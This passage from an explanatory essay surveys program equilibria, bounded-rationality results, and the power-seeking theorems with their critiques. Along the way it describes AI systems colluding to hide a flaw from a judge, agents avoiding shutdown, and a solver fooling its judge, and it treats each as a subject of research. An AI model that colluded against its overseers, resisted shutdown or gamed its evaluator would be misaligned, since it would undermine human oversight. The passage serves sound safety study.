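The theorem gives no figure for how large k must be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists this as an open problem. Finding a number first requires verifying one of the theorem's conditions for a specific proof system. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, have since formalized the theory of these limited programs in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Some of their results still depend on an open question about proof length.

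If FairBot tries every string of characters in turn, even a modest limit on proof length takes far too much computation. With 50 symbols, there are about 10^170 strings of 100 characters, and a useful proof would be much longer than 100 characters.

Critch and colleagues note that their results do not depend on the order in which the programs search for proofs. If both programs try the right proof first, they will cooperate within a fraction of a second. But there is no proof that a program that always defects will cooperate, so FairBot must check every candidate before defecting against it. A designer could limit FairBot to a short list of proofs, but it would then defect against cooperative programs that needed a proof not on the list. Levine suggests that an agent facing unfamiliar code could instead use graded confidence, such as the probabilities a logical inductor assigns.

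### Running the opponent's code

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a simpler design that does not need proofs. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would act against it and does the same. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

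When two copies meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level there is a chance ε that the program cooperates without simulating anything. The chain therefore eventually ends, and every program in it copies that cooperation, so both players always cooperate.

The choice of ε is a trade-off between the length of this chain and the risk of being exploited.

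| ε | Average number of simulations when two copies meet, per player | Program's payoff against a defector | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 19 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 3 | 0.75 | 1.50 |

Against a defector, the simulating program earns slightly less than the 1 that FairBot would earn. But it needs about 19 simulations at ε = 5%, while FairBot searches an astronomical number of strings. An opponent earns 2 by cooperating with the simulating program, which is more than it would earn by defecting as long as ε is below one half.

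Simulation also works when the opponent's code is hard to understand. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* notes that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about the output of a large neural network, but running the network is straightforward. The opponent must behave the same way in a simulation as in the real game, though, because an agent that could tell the difference might cooperate only when simulated.

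The simple design also fails with more than two players. In a three-player game, each program would have to simulate two others, and each simulation would start 2 − 2ε new ones on average, or 1.9 when ε = 5%. The expected number of simulations would then exceed 600 at the tenth level, and the process may never end.

Critch and colleagues reply that finding a proof can take less computation than simulation if the search starts with hypotheses that stop the regress. The two designs can also cooperate with each other, as *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses. If there is a proof that both will cooperate, FairBot finds it and cooperates. The simulating program then cooperates too, whether or not it runs the simulation, so Löb's theorem applies as before. But to simulate FairBot, the simulating program has to run FairBot's proof search, so it loses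 its computational advantage.

### When limited memory helps

FairBot cooperates only if its limit is high enough. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, ideal players always defect, but a limit can make cooperation possible.

Suppose two players meet for 100 rounds with the payoffs above, and both are finite automata. Tit for tat needs only two states. If both players use it, each earns 200, whereas ideal players earn 100 each. The only way to do better against tit for tat is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last one, which earns 201. An automaton needs 100 states to do this, because it has to count the rounds. If neither player can have more than 99 states, neither can improve on tit for tat, and cooperation in every round is an equilibrium.

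Neyman's theorem, from *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985), also covers automata that have more than enough states to count the rounds. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* states it for a game of T rounds and any whole number k. If T is large enough and both automata have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, there is an equilibrium with an average payoff within 1/k of full cooperation. The strategies can use up the extra states, for example by making each player keep track of a long pattern of moves, so that too few are left for counting. Once the number of states is exponential in T, however, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as for ideal players, and cooperation disappears.

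The theorem shows that near-cooperation is possible but doesn't guarantee it. Defecting in every round takes only one state, so mutual defection is an equilibrium whatever the size limit. The outcome also depends on how size is limited. In *Finite automata play the repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1986), players have no fixed cap but prefer the smaller of two machines that earn the same. Cooperation then cannot be the outcome, even if the game is repeated infinitely. If both players always cooperated, neither would ever use the states that punish defection. Each would therefore prefer a machine without those states, and the other could then defect without being punished.

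### Language models as players

According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysis of other programs proved so fragile in an early tournament, held in 2013, that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code.

Language models are better at predicting from a program's code whether it will cooperate. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against a player that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84% when all the names in the code were scrambled.

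That may be enough to make cooperation worthwhile, though it is far from proof. Suppose a program cooperates whenever it predicts that its opponent will, and is right with probability a. With the payoffs above, a cooperative opponent earns 2a on average and a defector earns 3 − 2a, so cooperation is the better choice if a is above 75%. At 84%, the cooperator earns 1.68 and the defector 1.32. But the benchmark's strategies were not written to deceive a reader, and an opponent could look for code that the model misjudges.

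Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play ten-round matches, and let it revise them after seeing the opponent's previous code. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. The researchers then calculated which instructions would spread if successful agents multiplied. In the prisoner's dilemma, populations told to cooperate and populations told to deceive were both stable. In a more complex game about collecting coins, agents told only to maximise their payoff took over. Because players in both games can respond to past moves, these results are weak evidence about cooperation that depends on reading code.

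Cooperation between AI systems is not always desirable. Two debaters could cooperate by both keeping quiet about a flaw that the judge needed to know about. Duclaux and colleagues model such collusion as mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, and vary how much each program knows about the other. In their experiments, equilibria could sustain more cooperation when the programs knew more about each other. A designer who wants AI systems to check each other may therefore have reason to limit what they can learn about each other.

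## From ideal-agent dangers to trained AI systems

Most of the theorems above show that ideal agents have some good property, such as safe self-modification, and the worry is that limited agents lose it. A theorem can also show that ideal agents are dangerous, in which case designers need to know whether the imperfect agents they train will share the danger.

The best-known warning of this kind concerns power. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom concluded that intelligent agents with very different final goals would probably pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as getting money and staying switched on, because these help with almost any goal. This idea is called instrumental convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned part of it into a theorem.

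### Counting goals

Suppose Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can choose between a cherry and an apple. Each of these three endings lasts forever. If we ignore the game's usual score, we can assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the endings in six ways.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
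| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Four of the six goals favour survival, and any three different values would give the same count. If death is the best ending, swapping its value with the cherry's or the apple's makes that fruit the best ending instead. So every goal that favours death has two counterparts that favour survival.

Turner and colleagues generalise this argument to agents that see everything in a world with finitely many states, receive a reward for each state they visit, and maximise their average reward over an endless future. Let D and D′ be two sets of long-run patterns of behaviour that the agent could settle into. D contains a copy of D′ if swapping the labels of some states turns every pattern in D′ into a pattern in D. A permutation of a reward function reassigns the same rewards to different states. If D contains a copy of D′ and the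 agent's other options involve different states, then for any reward function, at least as many of its permutations favour D over D′ as favour D′ over D.

So such an agent tends not to end up in any one final state, and shutdown is usually a single final state. By the same reasoning, a robot will probably not spend eternity at the exact centre of a room. But the robot can pass through the centre and leave again, whereas it cannot leave shutdown, so it has to avoid being switched off to end up anywhere else.

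The paper defines the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the highest discounted reward the agent can get starting from s, R(s) is the reward for already being in s, and γ is the discount factor. The expectation is over possible reward functions, and the first factor turns the total into an average per step. If every state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, Pac-Man's power is 1/2 once he is dead and 2/3 when he can still choose between the two fruits. If he could choose among nine fruits, it would be 9/10.

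This sense of "power" is mild, since even an agent that wants to help people has more power when it has more options. The definition does not mention other agents, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to gather resources at others' expense. Seeking power is also not always the best choice for most goals. Power is an average, so an option can have more of it by serving a few goals much better while serving most goals slightly worse.

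### Agents that are not optimal

No trained agent is optimal in a complicated world, but the swapping argument needs only an agent whose choices change in the right way when its goal changes. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) calls such an agent retargetable.

An agent's settings, θ, determine its choice between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The agent is n-retargetable from A to B if every θ that favours A has n permutations that favour B, and no two of these permuted settings are the same. The settings that favour B then outnumber those that favour A by at least n to 1. Pac-Man is 2-retargetable from death to fruit, and so is a worse player who considers only a few random plans and takes the best.

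The theorem also covers a quantilizer that treats all plans as equally likely before ranking them. It does not obviously cover one that starts from careful human behaviour, because swapping rewards does not change which plans a careful person would consider. An agent that always makes the same choice is not retargetable at all.

The prediction can reverse depending on whether the agent's settings attach rewards to actions or to final outcomes. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player starts with five possible actions. Suppose that all of them except climbing down the ladder are fatal. If rewards attach to actions, four times as many settings favour a fatal action as favour climbing down, so the prediction is that the agent will usually die. If rewards attach to final outcomes, most settings favour survival, so the prediction is that the agent will usually climb down and live.

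Retargetability also depends on competence. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for games, cannot find its way out of the first room, so no change of reward will make it leave. A learner that can explore the next three rooms is retargetable. If it stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword in another room, swapping their values makes it leave to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli therefore argue that a weak agent may be safe only because it cannot carry out dangerous plans, and they speculate that better training methods will produce more retargetable agents.

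They also expect a procedure that gradually approaches a power-seeking one to show the same tendency after a finite time. This holds for any one reward function without ties. The function has finitely many permutations, so the limited procedure eventually makes the same choice as the ideal one for all of them, and the counts then agree. The argument does not show how long this takes.

### Goals that fit the training data

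Designers train an agent to behave well, which rules out many goals, so the agent's goal is not chosen at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) examine how likely power-seeking is under the goals that remain.

Researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of each level in the game CoinRun. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had fitted the training data equally well.

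Krakovna and Kramar imagine that a trained agent enters a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. None of the states it can now reach appeared in training, so any swap of their rewards gives a goal that fits the training data just as well. Suppose that shutting down is best under some goal. It earns a reward r_off once. Another state s has reward r_s, and the agent can reach and revisit it so that its discounted number of visits is V. Since shutting down is best,

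r_off ≥ V · r_s

If V is above 1 and r_s is positive, r_off must be greater than r_s. If we swap the two rewards, shutting down earns only r_s while going to s earns V · r_off, so the agent carries on. If n states have V above 1, the agent carries on under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training data, ignoring ties.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that reaches s on step k and stays there has V = 0.9^(k−1)/0.1. This is above 1 if the agent arrives within 22 steps. With nine such states, the share would be at least 90%.

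This result is closer to a prediction about trained agents than the original theorem is, but it relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent learns a goal and that this goal is drawn at random from those that fit the data. Designers could also include shutdown in training, and the swaps would then change the training rewards.

The assumption that rewards are never negative matters even more. Suppose each state gives the agent a penalty between 1 and 3 per step, and the penalty for shutting down applies only once. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total penalty is at least 10 for carrying on and at most 3 for shutting down, so every permutation favours shutdown. This case is plausible because designers often add a small penalty per step to make an agent work quickly.

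### What does the count predict?

Turner came to doubt that his own theorems were very relevant to real AI. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues against the common expectation that a well-trained agent will try to maximise reward. In the training methods he discusses, reward controls how strongly each experience changes the network. This need not produce an agent that wants reward, just as feeding a dog for sitting need not produce a dog that thinks about training. In May 2023 he added a note to his earlier post *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

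A year later, in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024), he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". The essay includes Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope's analogy of a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers. There are about 100 million pairs of numbers up to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. A function that fits the training examples can give any answer to the other pairs, so one drawn at random would get a new pair right about once in 19,999 tries. Someone who counted functions would expect the network to fail on new pairs, but trained networks add them correctly.

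The analogy shows that counting functions is not enough to work out their probabilities, because training favours some functions over others, but it does not show that training favours safe goals. In the addition example, a simple rule explains all the data and is also the rule people want. But when an agent faces shutdown for the first time, a goal that favours shutdown and one that does not may both be simple. Working out which is more likely would require knowing how often training produces each goal, and Turner thinks nobody can yet calculate this for future systems.

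In his essay, Turner also limits his scepticism by excluding AI that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. Asked about very long training on tasks that reward only results, he agreed that it could be a very bad idea, because "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Developers now train language models to work as agents, so this exception covers much of what people worry about.

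Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent will not necessarily seek power just because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help him achieve many of his own goals, he says, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To support the usual warnings, one has to show that agents would seek power to a catastrophic degree and accept the harm to everyone else.

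He also objects to the counting itself. Suppose a designer replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states where the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. In the Pac-Man example, replacing death with eight harmless dream states would give ten possible endings, and 80% of goals would favour a dream state.

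If the theorem predicts real behaviour, designers have an easy way to make agents harmless. But if a sensible agent would treat all the dreams as much the same, the number of states should not have mattered, and the original argument about shutdown is no longer convincing either. I find the second possibility much more plausible, because real goals usually concern features of the world, such as how many people are healthy, and those do not vary independently from one dream to the next.

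Thorstad adds that permuting an agent's values reveals little about the agent. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with these values swapped would be a robber, but it does not follow that Thorstad could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more permutations that favour crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. Defenders could reply that his upbringing explains his values, and that designers do not yet know how reliably training instils such values in an AI system.

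The amount of power an agent could gain may also matter. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) accepts that power is useful for many goals but argues that this fact has limited predictive value. It predicts power-seeking more reliably if agents will have a chance to gain absolute or near-absolute power. One possible reason is that total control would help with nearly any goal, while a little extra power may not be worth the effort of getting it.

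### Reasoning from the ideal case

These disputes rest on a disagreement about whether ideal agents are evidence about real ones at all. Michael Cohen, who led the work on imitation described earlier, has argued that they are, because a competent agent needs a fairly accurate model of the world. An ideal Bayesian reasoner with enough hypotheses also ends up with an accurate model, so the two should make similar predictions. If a design is unsafe when an ideal reasoner runs it, a real version will therefore be either incompetent or unsafe too, unless small errors would for some particular reason steer the agent away from dangerous plans.

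The argument is partly right. If two predictors each have a KL divergence of at most 0.01 nats from the truth, their probabilities for any event can differ by at most 14 percentage points. If one gives a plan a 95% chance of success, the other gives it at least 81%. But they can still disagree about whether a rare disaster is possible. Accuracy about what has happened so far also does little to constrain forecasts about untried plans, and dangerous plans are often untried.

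Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that ideal agents are a different kind of thing from trained AI systems. He argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would be impossibly complex, and compared it to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. Turner at first replied that one can rule out some behaviour without predicting the rest. For example, nobody knows how Garry Kasparov will open a chess game, but he will not let a beginner checkmate him in two moves. Turner later wrote that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him was a serious error.

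Ngo has also asked whether rationality is more like momentum, which physicists can define exactly, or like evolutionary fitness, which is useful but messy. We can compare the fitness of two animals, but "perfect fitness" may not mean anything, and he suspects the same of perfect rationality. Abram Demski, who works on the theory of ideal agents, replies that biologists need the theory of evolution even though nobody can write down an organism's exact fitness. He also points out that security experts don't need an exact model of an attacker, and instead look for arguments that depend on a few very likely assumptions.

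Rohin Shah accepts that an imprecise theory can be useful, but only for conclusions close to the theory itself. Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates because the gates behave almost exactly as described, so errors don't accumulate across layers. A rough theory of rationality cannot support that many layers. Shah adds that a security argument needs assumptions about the system people actually build, which are hard to state in terms of an ideal agent.

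Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue in their 2024 work on preferences and alignment that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility, partly because it may reasonably have no preference between options that are hard to compare. If they are right, a better agent will not necessarily resemble the agents in Turner's theorems more closely.

### Are warnings more reliable than assurances?

An agent's limits can remove a danger as well as a guarantee. Ideal players always defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, but players with limited memory can cooperate. Similarly, the warning about power does not apply to DQN, because it cannot leave the first room. These cases count against the argument that warnings carry over to limited agents more easily than assurances do because a single flaw can make a safe design dangerous, while a dangerous design is unlikely to become safe by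 accident.

The stronger reason to take warnings seriously is that a proof of danger can justify precautions even when it probably doesn't apply to the real system. Suppose a proof depends on ten independent assumptions, each with a 90% chance of holding for that system. The chance that all ten hold is about 35%. That is high enough to justify precautions if the proof shows danger, but too low to justify trusting a powerful system if the proof shows safety, because wrongly trusting such a system would do more harm than taking unnecessary precautions.

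A warning still needs evidence. If each of the ten assumptions had even odds instead, the chance of all of them holding would be about one in a thousand. Precautions also have downsides, and Turner worries that some policies proposed in Washington rest on weak arguments. For the power-seeking theorems, the assumptions most in need of testing are that training produces agents with stable goals and that those goals are hard to predict from the training.

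### What trained systems learn

Small systems do sometimes learn the wrong goal. Besides the CoinRun agent, Thorstad describes one that was trained to open chests with keys but learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Another learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful, then cut down whole forests in new environments. These agents were competent, and their errors were systematic.

He doubts that such cases tell us much about systems with broader training. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understands the instruction better than a simple reward-maximiser would. It is much weaker evidence of how an agent would act during a long task, since a system can give the right answer when asked and still act differently.

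Not every case of an agent gaming its reward supports the theorems. Kenton and colleagues' solver learned to fool its judge, but training had directly rewarded it for doing so. Turner distinguishes this from an agent that decides on its own to pursue reward in situations where it was never trained to. He acknowledges one argument that such agents could arise, which is that human brains learn partly from reward and people often come to care about something close to it.

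Some evidence also suggests that larger language models are more like expected-utility maximisers. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then tested how well a single utility function could account for each model's choices. The fit was better for larger models, whose preferences also came closer to satisfying the axioms of expected utility.

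In 2026, Alexander Hägele and colleagues separated the errors that a model repeats on every attempt from those that vary at random between attempts. An ideal agent with the wrong goal would make only repeated errors. The longer models spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of their errors that were random, and in several settings this share was larger for more capable models.

These findings are compatible because answering one question is very different from carrying out a long task. An agent that takes the action its utility function ranks highest 98% of the time looks highly coherent on any single choice, but it has only a 36% chance of making 50 choices without an error. Such errors could spoil a long plan to avoid shutdown, but they would offer much less protection against an agent that can notice and correct its mistakes.
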